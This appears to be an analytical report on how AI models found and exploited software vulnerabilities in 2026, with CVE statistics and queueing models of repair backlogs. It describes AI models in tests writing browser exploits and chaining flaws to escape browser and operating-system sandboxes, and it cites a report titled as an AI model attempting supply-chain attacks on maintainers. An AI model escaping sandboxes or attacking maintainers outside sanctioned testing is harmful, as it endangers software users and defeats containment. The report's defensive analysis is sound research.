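Most of the flaws AI finds are much less useful to an attacker than that. Anthropic regularly tests its models on about a thousand open-source projects and grades the worst crash a model can cause from 1 (a basic crash) to 5 (full control over what the program does next). Carlini and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of roughly 7,000 entry points in these projects. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each caused about 250 crashes at the two lowest grades and one at grade 3. Mythos Preview caused 595 at the two lowest grades, a handful at grades 3 and 4, and ten at grade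 5, which is fewer than 2% of its crashes.

Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 differed more at writing exploits for Firefox. Opus 4.6 had succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when the researchers repeated the experiment. The figure counts successful attempts to exploit a set of flaws that Mozilla had already fixed in the next version, so the 181 usable attacks described in Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) are not 181 separate flaws. The exploits worked against Firefox's JavaScript engine running by itself. In the full browser, an attacker would also have to escape the sandbox, which keeps a web page's code away from the rest of the computer.

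Barriers like this often hold. A writer at Red Hat, a Linux supplier, used one of this year's kernel flaws inside a container, a sealed-off area for running a program. The writer gained full control of the container almost at once but could not reach the host machine. According to Bugcrowd, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, Copy Fail did not affect some isolated systems, including Firecracker and gVisor, because programs inside them do not share the host machine's kernel.

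However, the barriers are also software, and AI has found flaws in them. Anthropic's list of public CVE records includes one for a high-severity flaw in Firecracker. In one test, Mythos Preview combined four vulnerabilities to escape both a browser's sandbox and the operating system's. In another, it found that a program running in a virtual machine could write into the host's memory, but it failed to turn this into a working exploit.

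Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, found several zero-days in a browser and combined them into a successful attack in 29 hours. The investigators then discovered that their test version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public one. Astra adapted the attack to the public version in another 12 hours. OpenAI is withholding the product names, so outsiders can't yet judge how many people the flaws put at risk.

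### How new are the flaws?

A finding can be new because nobody had reported that particular flaw, or because it is a new kind of mistake. A flaw's old age is good evidence that nobody had reported it. The Hacker News (2026) describes a 29-year-old flaw, even older than the one in OpenBSD, in Squid, a program that passes on web requests for many users. In some circumstances, the flaw could leak one user's unencrypted requests to another.

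A flaw's age is a weaker sign of how hard it was to find, because some old code has had little attention. FFmpeg and OpenBSD are convincing tests, since experts and automated tools had examined both for years. Lbath and colleagues reserve the top grade on their correctness scale for AI systems that match experts' precision on such code. Anthropic's 5,087 reports went to 680 projects. Some of these, such as OpenSSL, Linux and PostgreSQL, have had years of expert scrutiny, but nobody has published a comparable record of how closely most of the others have been examined.

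Many of the flaws were already known. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that about a third of OpenAI's 948 Linux flaws were already under public discussion, which still leaves more than 600 in one of the most closely watched programs in the world. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identifies 18 flaws in Anthropic's public ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. VulnCheck, where Garrity works, had earlier pointed to an OpenSSL flaw that AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

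The "true positive rate" in Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer does not intend to fix. The 94.2% therefore measures how many findings are real, not how many are new. In November Anthropic lowered three of its totals, including the number of flaws reported to maintainers, mainly because many of its reports had turned out to duplicate one another.

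New kinds of mistake are much rarer. About two-thirds of the 95 CVE records that Anthropic lists involve a program reading or writing outside its allotted memory, or using memory after giving it up. Programmers have been making both mistakes for decades. The high share of memory errors partly reflects where Anthropic looked. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on them because critical software is full of code that allows them, the team had expertise in them, and a standard tool can confirm them automatically. Flaws like the one in wolfSSL have no such automatic check, so the share of reported memory errors that prove real may not carry over to them.

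The Red Hat writer noticed the same repetition in Linux, where four major flaws appeared within about two weeks. They were in different parts of the kernel, but all used variations of one pattern. OpenAI reports at least ten previously unknown techniques from its Linux run, but these are ways of exploiting flaws. A new way to exploit a familiar mistake can still matter a great deal to defenders, because it can make a flaw they had thought harmless into a dangerous one.

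### Who decides that a flaw is severe?

A flaw on Anthropic's dashboard can have three severity ratings, one from Claude, one from the outside firm that reviewed it and one from the maintainer. In April the firms' reviewers gave the same rating as Claude on 89% of 198 reports. By November they had done so on 88.0% of 1,868 reports, and their ratings were within one level of Claude's on 97.9%.

Claude's Critical ratings were less reliable than the overall rate suggests. It rated 302 of the 1,868 findings Critical, and the firms agreed on 170 of them, or 56%. They lowered 110 to High and the other 22 to Medium or Low. By contrast, they left 96% of Claude's High ratings unchanged.

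These figures also look better than the ones from May. Of the findings that Claude had rated High or Critical and reviewers had judged real, 96% were still High or Critical after review in the November table, compared with only 69% in May. Claude may have become better at rating severity, but the two samples also differ. The November table covers only findings in Anthropic's ledger, which records flaws that Anthropic has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic reports the severe ones first. A finding that a firm had rated less severe than Claude did would be less likely to be in the ledger, so the table probably overstates how often the firms agree with Claude.

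Maintainers disagree with Claude's severity ratings more than the firms do. About five months into the programme, Garrity compared the ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them High or Critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity suspects that the model makes a generic judgement, without instructions from someone who knows how to assess severity. Anthropic says that maintainers have their own rules, which Claude doesn't have access to, so a flaw rated Critical in one project may be rated Low in another.

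Both explanations point to missing context. A memory error in a feature that almost nobody turns on is less urgent than the same error in code that handles every connection, and the maintainer usually knows how the code is used. The maintainer's rating is therefore the better guide to risk when the two conflict, though maintainers can also misjudge how other people use their software. If the same gap held across Anthropic's findings, maintainers would agree with a little over half of Claude's serious ratings. For comparison, Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, searched its own systems with Mythos Preview and found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them High or Critical.

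### How far selective reporting flatters the results

AI companies choose which flaws to describe. Carlini and colleagues discussed a few that they found particularly interesting. They could not have discussed many more in April, because maintainers had fixed fewer than 1% of the total. VulnCheck searched the public CVE records that month and found 40 that credited Anthropic's researchers, only one of which named Project Glasswing.

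In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) welcomed the findings in June but objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release. Schneier also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. Independent tests contradict this, at least for writing exploits. In *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, Mosk (2026) cites a US government evaluation in which Mythos Preview scored 57.2 on developing exploits, while the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI scored 38.1 and 40.7. The evidence that Mythos is better at finding flaws is weaker, because Mozilla's tenfold increase could partly reflect a longer or more thorough search.

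Anthropic's ledger partly addresses the complaint about secrecy. For each flaw it can't yet describe publicly, Anthropic publishes a hash, a short code computed from the text of the report. When the report comes out, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This prevents Anthropic from inventing or improving a finding afterwards, but it doesn't show that the finding matters.

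Garrity checked the ledger and found 202 patched flaws, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421. The ledger also had more withdrawn or duplicate entries than fixed ones, which made Garrity doubt Anthropic's claim at the time that 91.4% of its findings were real. That count doesn't justify the doubt, because Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when it edits the report and gives it a new hash. But only one of the five supposed vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview found in curl, a widely used download tool, turned out to be real.

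The better evidence comes from software makers that searched their own code and fixed the flaws they found, as Mozilla did. Mosk found that firms with early access to Mythos Preview disclosed far more vulnerabilities with no detectable fall in measured quality. No source gives the number of flaws that a model missed. Lbath and colleagues measure correctness by the share of reported findings that turn out to be correct, because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains.

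### What a finding costs, and who does the work

Published costs cover model use but leave out most of the human labour. The OpenBSD search cost a few hundred dollars for each of its several dozen findings, most of which were less serious than the 27-year-old flaw. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg cost about $10,000 and found several important flaws, three of which FFmpeg's developers had fixed by April. OpenAI's Linux run was more expensive, at roughly $1,280 per flaw according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026), but that price included a working exploit and a draft patch. The price rises to about $1,900 per flaw if the count excludes the third that were already under public discussion.

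"Without human intervention" can still mean that people check the results. On the scale that Lbath and colleagues use, such checks do not reduce a system's autonomy if they happen afterwards. By that standard, agents were finding, proving and patching real flaws by themselves by October 2025. In its Astra tests, OpenAI barred human experts from helping with the search, even by suggesting ideas, but they checked what the model found. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), a programme to help open-source maintainers, also has security engineers review the model's findings.

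Anthropic has been unable to keep up this checking. In April its contractors were validating every report before it went to a maintainer, but Carlini and colleagues warned that this might have to change. By November, 3,225 of its 5,087 reports (63%) had gone out without review by an outside firm, leaving maintainers to check them. Some maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings.

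## How much did disclosed flaws increase in 2026, and how much is due to AI?

The lists from Anthropic, OpenAI and Mozilla cover only what particular models found. To learn whether AI has changed the total, Lbath and colleagues examined the public records of all disclosed flaws. Their study appeared in November 2026, and three of its six authors work at NIST, the US standards agency. They used about a decade of data to examine each of seven disputed questions. For the number and severity of flaws, they used the CVE list as it stood on 31 October, which held 304,028 records published since 2018. Each record gives the issuing organisation and the type of mistake. It usually also includes a severity rating, and sometimes the finder's name.

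Lbath and colleagues acknowledge that their before-and-after comparison can show when a change happened but cannot prove what caused it, because no programs untouched by AI were available as a control group.

### The counts

Issuers published 39,638 vulnerability records from January to October 2025 and 89,749 in the same months of 2026, or 2.3 times as many. The monthly count nearly quadrupled during 2026, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. The number of records rose for every type of vulnerability and for about two thirds of the largest issuers. But GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft together accounted for two thirds of the increase.

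Growth nearly stopped in November. *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026), a running count by the research group Epoch AI, uses the same list and gives 17,001 records for October and 17,223 for November, an increase of 1%. The daily average rose more, by 5%, because November is a day shorter.

| Month | Records | High or Critical | Share of rated records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, monthly average | 3,983 | 1,634 | 44% |
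| January 2026 | 4,275 | 2,035 | 50% |
| February | 4,417 | 1,905 | 45% |
| March | 5,923 | 2,926 | 51% |
| April | 5,649 | 2,561 | 47% |
| May | 6,824 | 3,247 | 53% |
| June | 7,815 | 4,125 | 55% |
| July | 9,756 | 5,421 | 58% |
| August | 12,252 | 7,045 | 61% |
| September | 14,922 | 7,748 | 57% |
| October | 17,001 | 8,492 | 53% |
| November | 17,223 | 7,995 | 51% |

One flat month after six months of steep growth is weak evidence of a peak. Help Net Security warns that the count often dips only because people are on holiday or ill. Another 3,291 records appeared in the first five days of December, a faster pace than November's, although four of those days were weekdays.

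Other counters get slightly different totals. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that VulnCheck had counted 100,222 records for the year on 13 November, while the website CVE.ICU had 97,664 the next morning. The gap is under 3%, too small to affect the conclusion that the number has more than doubled.

Most of the increase in Microsoft's figures came late in the year. The kernel maintainer Greg KH counted 843 CVE records for Microsoft in the whole first half of 2026. The company publishes most of its fixes once a month, on "Patch Tuesday". In July it fixed 622 flaws, then a record, according to Hendrix and Faler. *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday* (Otto, 2026) gives 1,413 for October, the current record, and 1,094 for November, of which 726 were in Windows.

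Other large technology organisations saw a similar jump. Epoch AI (2026) limited its analysis to 21 of them, including Google, Apple, Cisco and the Linux project, to exclude noisy submissions from less reputable sources. Before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, the group had never published more than about 490 records rated High or Critical in a month. It published around 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July.

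### Severity and age

Lbath and colleagues found that the share of records rated High or Critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July–October 2026. A change in which organisations issued the records could have caused this, so they recalculated the share with the set of issuers fixed to that of 2025. The recalculated share was 38% in 2023, 42% in 2024, 46% in 2025 and 57% in July–October 2026, so it was already rising before 2026, but more slowly.

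The four-month average also hides a decline in Epoch AI's data, where the share fell from a peak of 61% in August to 51% in November. The number of High and Critical records also fell slightly in November, but 1,493 of that month's records had no rating yet, compared with 866 of October's, so later ratings could erase the fall.

AI could also have inflated the severity ratings. Catanzaro (2026), who works on the Linux desktop system GNOME and sees many AI-written reports, complains in *The Era of Software Quality, or the Era of Ostriches?* that they often exaggerate how severe a flaw is. If the exaggeration reached the CVE records, those that credit an AI system should have higher ratings than others. Lbath and colleagues found that records crediting AI were about as likely to be rated High or Critical as other records from the same issuers.

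Comparisons with much earlier years are less reliable. In Epoch AI's data, 58% of the 2021 records have no severity rating, so any percentage of all "critical" flaws leaves out many old ones that may have been just as serious. This applies to a remark quoted in *AI Vulnerability Finding* (Schneier, 2026) on 2 November, that people had found 3% of all "critical" bugs in recorded history in the previous month. The records also show when an issuer published a flaw, which can be long after somebody found it.

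Lbath and colleagues measured the age of flaws by finding the release that introduced each one, which they could do for most Linux kernel records but only 2 to 3% of the others. Among flaws of known age, the monthly number of High and Critical flaws at least ten years old was 6 to 11 times higher in July to October 2026 than the 2025 average. The range covers four groups: the Linux kernel, Windows, open-source packages and other software with dated releases. Epoch AI's count of all High and Critical records rose by a factor of 4.4 over the same period. Old flaws therefore became more common mainly because all flaws did, though their share of the dated records also rose by 6 to 9 percentage points.

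### How many of these flaws did AI find?

Records that name an AI system as the finder increased from 268 in 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. They made up between 2.4% and 2.8% of all records in each quarter. Lbath and colleagues counted a record if its credits, or a list published by an AI company or a software vendor, named an AI system or its operator. Their count is a lower bound, because most records don't name any tool, and those that name an AI system come from only a few dozen organisations each quarter.

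Microsoft's credits illustrate the problem. In May, Rapid7 (2026) noticed that Microsoft was crediting an internal team called WARP with finding several critical flaws. The team had first appeared in the credits a month earlier, and Rapid7 could only speculate that it knew a lot about AI-powered research.

Even flaws that an AI company has announced may take months to appear in CVE records. By 2 November, Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to maintainers, but these had led to only 733 published identifiers, some of which were GitHub's own rather than CVE numbers. VulnCheck credits Anthropic with 442 CVE records up to 9 November, about 0.5% of the year's total.

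It is odd that the share naming an AI system stayed flat while the total nearly quadrupled. If AI was driving the growth, its share should have risen. Let *a* be the share of records whose flaw AI found, and *r* the share of those records that name the AI. Then

share of all records that name an AI system = *a* × *r* ≈ 2.5%.

If AI found 20% of the flaws early in the year and 60% by October, the share of its finds that were credited to it fell from one in eight to one in 24. The flat share of records crediting AI could therefore reflect either a constant contribution from AI or a growing one that people mention less often as the tools become ordinary.

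People who receive the reports give much higher estimates. Catanzaro wrote in October that the "overwhelming majority" of vulnerability reports were now AI-generated, and that a project that banned them might as well ban all vulnerability reports. This is valuable first-hand testimony about reports, but some reports are wrong or duplicates and never become CVE records. An AI-generated report may also describe a flaw that a person found by hand. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck, whom Cornelißen quotes, said that AI-assisted searching was driving "a majority of what we're seeing".

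In Epoch AI's data, the number of records grew by about 20% from 2024 to 2025. At the same rate, issuers would have published about 47,700 records from January to October 2026. They published 42,000 more than that, an excess equal to 47% of all records for those months and 70% of those for October alone. By this rough calculation, Bressers's estimate is plausible for recent months if AI caused most of the excess. For the whole year, it would be right only if AI also found flaws that people would otherwise have found without it. That probably happened, since researchers who used to search by hand now have AI tools.

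### Other explanations for the increase

The CVE Program's decision to let more organisations issue records can't explain much of the 2026 increase, although Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard of vulnerabilities and attacks, lists it as one reason for the growth. Four of the six issuers behind most of the increase, Microsoft, Oracle, Chrome and the Linux kernel, were already issuing records for flaws in their own software.

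The figures for the other two, GitHub and VulnCheck, are harder to interpret because both had expanded their cataloguing and were adding old flaws, as FIRST noted in June. A flaw found in 2019 that VulnCheck numbered in 2026 counts towards 2026. Lbath and colleagues do not separate such records from new discoveries, so part of the increase may be flaws found in earlier years. But VulnCheck also receives new reports. VulnCheck (2026) wrote in May that its reporting service had at first received a flood of poor submissions, and that their quality had since noticeably improved while the volume stayed high.

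Numbering policies can also inflate the count. The Linux kernel team began issuing records in February 2024 and numbers many ordinary bug fixes because "any bug could be a security bug". The blogger Jericho (2026) points out that the team knows some of its records will not be real vulnerabilities. But this policy was already two years old when the surge began. According to *The Linux Kernel Is Approaching 2,000 CVEs Per Release*, each kernel release fixed about 500 numbered flaws until the 7.0 series began this year, and the number had risen to more than 1,500 by version 7.2. Most were lower-priority flaws, often in old or obscure code for hardware.

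Jericho also recalls that an increase of more than 6,000 records in 2021 caused similar alarm, and that the total fell slightly the next year. The increase in the first ten months of 2026 was about eight times as large.

Some projects now publish reports sooner, which can raise the count temporarily. GNOME (2026) cut its disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported from 1 August, so reports from early June and early August became due for disclosure at about the same time. GNOME is too small to affect the total, but the same change at many projects would temporarily raise the autumn figures.

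New software also adds flaws. OpenClaw, a recent program for running AI agents, had 495 CVE records in the first half of 2026, more than Oracle. But new code cannot contain ten-year-old flaws, so the increase in disclosures of those is one of the better reasons to think people are searching existing code more effectively.

The difference between types of issuer is also evidence of better searching. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own software as in 2025. That number had not grown by more than a factor of 1.3 in any previous year since 2019. Third parties, such as independent researchers and reward programmes, published 1.6 times as many records as in 2025. Vendors always had full access to their own code, so Lbath and colleagues infer that code owners have gained the most from AI so far. Alternatively, vendors may previously have fixed flaws they found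 themselves without requesting numbers, and may now be requesting them. Greg KH complains that some vendors still submit only the flaws they feel like submitting.

### More people are looking

In 2026, 43% of records name a finder. From January to October, these records credited 10,326 different finders, up from 3,987 a year earlier. New finders, meaning those not credited in any earlier record since 2018, received 70% of the credits. This share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025, when it was 51%. Finders are counted by name, so an experienced researcher who joins a new company and is credited under the company's name can be counted as new. But that was also true in earlier years, so it would not explain why the trend reversed.

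Cyber Daily's *AI revolution?* (2026) reports that people reported four times as many vulnerabilities across GitHub from January to March as in the previous 90 days, while the number of people reporting them more than doubled. Unless that number also quadrupled, each person reported more flaws on average, as one would expect if the work had become easier.

Epoch AI says the increase is almost certainly due in part to flaws becoming easier to find, but adds that greater interest in looking for them may also have contributed. The two are difficult to separate because publicity about AI attracts people who had never searched for flaws, and AI then enables them to find some. Most of these newcomers would probably have found very little without the tools.

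Mythos Preview was not the only cause, because the increase at twenty large vendors was already under way in February, two months before the model was announced (Poleg, 2026, *Critical and high severity cybersecurity vulnerabilities from major vendors*). Anthropic's partners had the model before it was public, which may have affected the March figures, but other capable models were on general sale by then. AI in general is the most likely cause of most of the growth beyond the usual yearly increase, though its share could be much lower if GitHub and VulnCheck added many old flaws.

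### Latent flaws and danger

The number of CVE records does not measure how many latent flaws remain. Suppose a program contains 1,000 latent flaws, and researchers find 10 in one year and 100 the next with better tools. The count has risen tenfold, but only 890 latent flaws remain, assuming developers fixed the ones found and added no new ones. Researchers could have found the same numbers in a program that started with 100,000. A vendor that searches its products thoroughly will also have more records than one that barely looks, so Poleg treats these figures as a measure of disclosure and not of how insecure a product is.

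Some flaws are never recorded in any registry. Help Net Security gives the example of flaws in throwaway applications that AI assistants write on demand.

The number of disclosed flaws also doesn't measure danger. Microsoft fixed 1,094 flaws in November, and attackers were known to be using one of them. According to Cornelißen, VulnCheck finds that attackers consistently exploit about 1.4% of disclosed flaws. At that rate, twice as many disclosed flaws would mean twice as many exploited ones. Direct counts of attacks have risen more slowly than that. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities by 27 November, up 45% from 224 in 2025.

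Zero Day Clock avoids dividing the number of exploited flaws by the number of CVE records, partly because allowing more organisations to issue records increased only the number of records. The two numbers can also refer to different flaws, since attackers keep using old ones. In the first week of September, decoy machines set up to observe attacks still recorded attempts to exploit flaws with CVE identifiers from 2017 and 2018.

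## When does a backlog of unfixed flaws grow?

A backlog grows when flaws are reported faster than maintainers can fix them. Whether the backlog is temporary or permanent depends on how many undiscovered flaws remain, how quickly developers add new ones and how many repairs maintainers can make. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (Faghani, 2026) models these quantities with queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines.

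### Latent flaws and the backlog

The model divides unfixed flaws into latent flaws, U, and the backlog, B. Developers add to U when they write faulty code, searchers move flaws from U to B by finding them, and maintainers remove flaws from B by repairing them. For a single program, in slightly simplified form:

dU/dt = η − kλU

dB/dt = θkλU − r

The left-hand sides are the rates at which U and B change. Developers add η new flaws a month. With ordinary tools, people find a share λ of the latent flaws each month, and AI multiplies that rate by k. A share θ of the findings needs a repair, and maintainers make r repairs a month, up to their capacity μ. Faghani's full version also subtracts latent flaws that disappear undiscovered when developers rewrite or retire the code.

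Suppose a program has 1,000 latent flaws and developers add 4 a month. People find 1% of the latent flaws each month, every finding needs a repair, and maintainers can repair 15 a month. Without AI (k = 1), people at first find 10 flaws a month. Maintainers can repair them all, so no backlog forms.

Now suppose AI makes discovery ten times faster. Reports jump to 100 a month and then decline as the latent flaws run down. After t months the monthly rate is

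4 + 96e^(−0.1t).

The backlog grows until this rate falls to 15, which takes nearly 22 months. By then 612 flaws are waiting for repair. The maintainers then slowly reduce the backlog, and they clear it after about 87 months, or more than seven years.

| AI speed-up (k) | New flaws a month (η) | Repair capacity a month (μ) | Peak backlog | Month of peak | Month cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
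| 1 | 4 | 15 | None | — | — |
| 10 | 4 | 15 | 612 | 22 | 87 |
| 10 | 4 | 30 | 360 | 13 | 36 |
| 100 | 4 | 15 | 935 | 5 | 91 |
| 10 | 20 | 15 | No peak | — | Never |

The clearing time is roughly the number of old flaws discovered divided by the spare repair capacity, μ − η. In the second row that is 960 ÷ 11, or 87 months. Doubling the maintainers' capacity from 15 to 30 raises their spare capacity from 11 to 26, so the clearing time falls by more than half. Making discovery another ten times faster, from k = 10 to k = 100, makes the peak higher and earlier but hardly changes the clearing time.

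Faghani gives separate conditions for avoiding a backlog in the short run and the long run. No backlog forms in the short run if θkλU < μ, which in this example means that k must be below 1.5. In the long run, average arrivals must be lower than average repair capacity. The program in the last row of the table fails the long-run condition, because developers add 20 flaws a month and maintainers can repair only 15. AI makes its backlog start growing sooner, but even without AI, growth would start after about 69 months.

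### What faster discovery changes

After the surge, the number of reports a month settles at η, whatever k is. Searchers can't go on finding more flaws than developers add, because the latent flaws would run out. But a higher k leaves fewer flaws latent. In the example, the number of latent flaws settles at 400 without AI and at 40 with the tenfold speed-up. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) uses a model where flaws appear and come to light at random times, and also shows that flaws join the repair queue at the rate developers create them, however quickly defenders find them.

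This makes a temporary surge hard to tell from a permanent one at first. With k = 10, reports start at 100 a month whether developers add 4 flaws a month or 20. Six months later the rates are 57 and 64, a difference a maintainer could easily mistake for ordinary variation. After two years they are 13 and 27, and the difference is obvious. In reality k rises gradually, as more people take up the tools each month and the tools improve. Reports can therefore rise for some time, as the CVE counts did for most of 2026, before they fall.

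The backlog also gives a misleading picture of how many unfixed flaws a program has. Adding the two equations, with θ = 1, gives

d(U + B)/dt = η − r.

Discovery cancels out of the total because finding a flaw only moves it from U to B. The program is as faulty as before until someone repairs it. Faster discovery can reduce the total by giving maintainers with spare capacity something to repair. In the example, when the backlog peaks at 612, the program also has 150 latent flaws, for a total of 762 unfixed flaws. Without AI, it would have no backlog at that point but 883 unfixed flaws, all of them latent. By the time the backlog clears, the totals are about 40 with AI and 650 without.

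Defenders' searches therefore don't make the program more dangerous by themselves, but the danger rises if attackers also search faster. Suppose attackers find 0.1% of the unfixed flaws each month. Without AI, they would find about 0.9 flaws a month at the time of the peak. If AI made them ten times faster too, they would find 7.6. By the time the backlog cleared, they would find only 0.4 a month, fewer than the 0.65 they would have found if nobody had AI. *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also forecasts that AI discovery favours defenders in the long run, but that slow updates and old systems leave people acutely vulnerable for a while.

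The danger also rises if reports leak, because attackers then don't have to find the flaws themselves. Someone who broke into the maintainers' private tracker at the peak would get 612 reports. Publishing a fix before users can install it has a similar effect on a smaller scale, as happened with Copy Fail.

### Waiting times near full capacity

Faghani's equations describe smooth flows, so no backlog forms while arrivals stay below capacity. Real reports come irregularly and some repairs take much longer than others, so queues form earlier than that. In the standard model that Cosandal and colleagues use, the average time from a report's arrival to the completed repair is

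1 / (μ − a),

where a is the number of reports a month. With a capacity of 15, the average is about three days for 4 reports a month, ten days for 12 and a month for 14. At 14.9 it is ten months. Maintainers can't save up a quiet week for use in a busy one, and with almost no spare capacity they take a very long time to recover from each busy period.

This formula is probably too optimistic. Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, examined 4,410 vulnerabilities in 260 open-source projects between December 2016 and May 2024. The reports came in bursts, and very long repairs were far more common than in the standard model. Yun and colleagues prove that when repair times vary this much, a large backlog tends to persist, even if new flaws arrive at random. Repair capacity also varied between periods, from about 30 to 270 on their scale.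 A project can therefore meet the long-run condition on average and still be overloaded for many months.

The capacity to fix flaws can be measured. *Organizational Security Resource Estimation via Vulnerability Queueing* (Etcibasi, Dobos and Koksal, 2026) estimates it from the dates on which people reported and fixed flaws, and reports an accuracy of 91–96%. The paper tests the method on open-source projects and on a logistics company's private records. No comparable method exists for counting latent flaws.

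### Fixing severe flaws first

The conditions so far treat all flaws alike, but a maintainer who can't fix everything will usually start with the worst. If a share s of the findings is severe and maintainers always repair those first, the severe flaws don't pile up as long as

sθkλU < μ.

In the example with k = 10, a severe share of 10% would mean at most 10 severe reports a month, which is within the capacity of 15. The backlog would still reach 612, but it would contain almost no severe flaws. Even the program whose developers add 20 flaws a month could keep up with its severe ones indefinitely.

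The benefit shrinks when many flaws are severe. From July to October 2026, 56% of CVE records had a High or Critical rating. At that share, the maintainers in the example would initially receive 56 severe reports a month. Their backlog of severe flaws would peak at about 226 and take more than three years to clear, assuming that severe flaws need no more work than others. Meanwhile, they would fix none of the less severe flaws, which attackers can sometimes combine into a serious attack.

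Sorting flaws by severity also takes time. Faghani defines the triage load, L, as the number of actionable reports divided by the number that staff can assess, and assumes that the quality of triage is

Q = 1 / (1 + c(L − 1))

when L is above 1. The constant c sets how quickly quality falls under overload. If c is 1 and maintainers receive 100 reports a month but can assess only 25, Q falls to a quarter. The model then counts each unrepaired flaw as four times as dangerous, because urgent flaws wait behind trivial ones. Faghani chose the formula for its simplicity and not from measurements. The mechanism is plausible, though, given how often Claude and maintainers disagree about severity.

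### The window of exposure

A backlog counts the flaws open at one time, but the risk from each flaw also depends on how long it stays open and who can use it. Schneier (2000), in *Crypto-Gram*, called this period the "window of exposure". The risk rises when someone announces the flaw, rises much faster once someone publishes an automatic attack tool, and falls as people install the patch. Total exposure is the area under the curve of risk against time. Defenders can lower the curve by keeping information away from attackers, or shorten it by patching sooner. Schneier thought that neither would be enough, because hundreds of windows overlap, with some opening while others close. He recommended detecting attacks and responding to them, a service his company sold.

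The average number of windows open at once equals the rate at which they open multiplied by their average length, a rule from queueing theory. In the example with k = 10, developers add 4 flaws a month, and in the long run each stays latent for 10 months on average, which gives the 40 latent flaws mentioned earlier.

*Windows of Vulnerability* (Arbaugh, Fithen and McHugh, 2000) compared the idea with reports of computer break-ins collected by the CERT Coordination Center. It studied the three vulnerabilities that appeared in the most incidents from 1996 to 1999. One was in phf, a directory program that came with popular web servers. Its discoverer published the details in February 1996, and corrections followed within weeks. The first attack script appeared in June, and break-ins rose sharply in August and continued until November 1998. For all three vulnerabilities, a patch had been available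 for at least a month before the reported break-ins. The paper concluded that automating an attack does more to cause widespread break-ins than disclosing the flaw does.

Three notorious flaws are a small and unrepresentative sample, and victims decided for themselves whether to report. But the finding matters for the forecast, because AI now writes exploits, so automatic attack tools could appear sooner. Faghani gives the exposure window for one flaw as

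max(0, T − δ/m),

where T is the time from discovery to repair, δ is the time an exploit would ordinarily take to write, and m is the attackers' speed-up. If the repair takes 40 days and an exploit ordinarily takes 30, the window lasts 10 days. With exploits written ten times faster it lasts 37 days, although the maintainers have not become any slower.

Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, working at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, fitted a fuller model of this race to earlier measurements. They considered flaws that become public before a patch exists, about 22% of the total in their data. They multiplied two shares: the systems that are still unpatched t days after disclosure, and the vulnerabilities for which an exploit exists by then. They took the second share from a public exploit database, as

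0.135 × t^0.349 × e^(−0.00079t).

The share of flaws with an exploit rises quickly and then flattens, because nobody ever writes an exploit for some flaws. Patches mostly arrive soon after disclosure, but installation is slow, and it takes about 100 days after a patch appears for half the systems to be updated. The share of flaws with an exploit multiplied by the share of systems still unpatched peaks at 41% on day 55 and is still 8.5% after a year.

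Installation is therefore the delay that matters most. Writing patches instantly would make little difference to the curve, though instant exploits would raise it markedly. According to CSET's *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields*, a one-page summary of the research, installing patches five times faster would lower the peak by about 25%. If AI wrote both exploits and patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without AI, because half the systems would still not have installed the patch and all of those would face a working exploit. The parameters behind these figures come from studies published between 2015 and 2018, so the direction of the effects is more reliable today than the percentages.

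### When attackers search too

Lohn and Jackson's race starts only when a flaw becomes public. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled the earlier search for zero-days. Suppose a system has N latent flaws, attackers find A of them at random and defenders find D. The expected number that attackers have and defenders don't is

A × (N − D) / N.

If software has 1,000 flaws and attackers and defenders put equal effort into finding them, attackers get 90 zero-days when each side finds 100 flaws, 250 when each finds 500, and 90 again when each finds 900. So better tools for both sides help attackers until each side can find half the flaws, and after that they help defenders. This is because the two sides mostly find different flaws at first, but later the defenders have found nearly all of them and few unknown ones are left for attackers to use.

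Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as defenders find it, which leaves out the backlog of flaws that have been found but not fixed. Suppose each side has found 900 of the 1,000 flaws but maintainers have repaired only 300. Attackers then have 630 usable flaws on average, rather than the 90 they would have if maintainers had repaired every flaw the defenders found. Defenders benefit from the second half of the curve only if they both find and repair most of the flaws.

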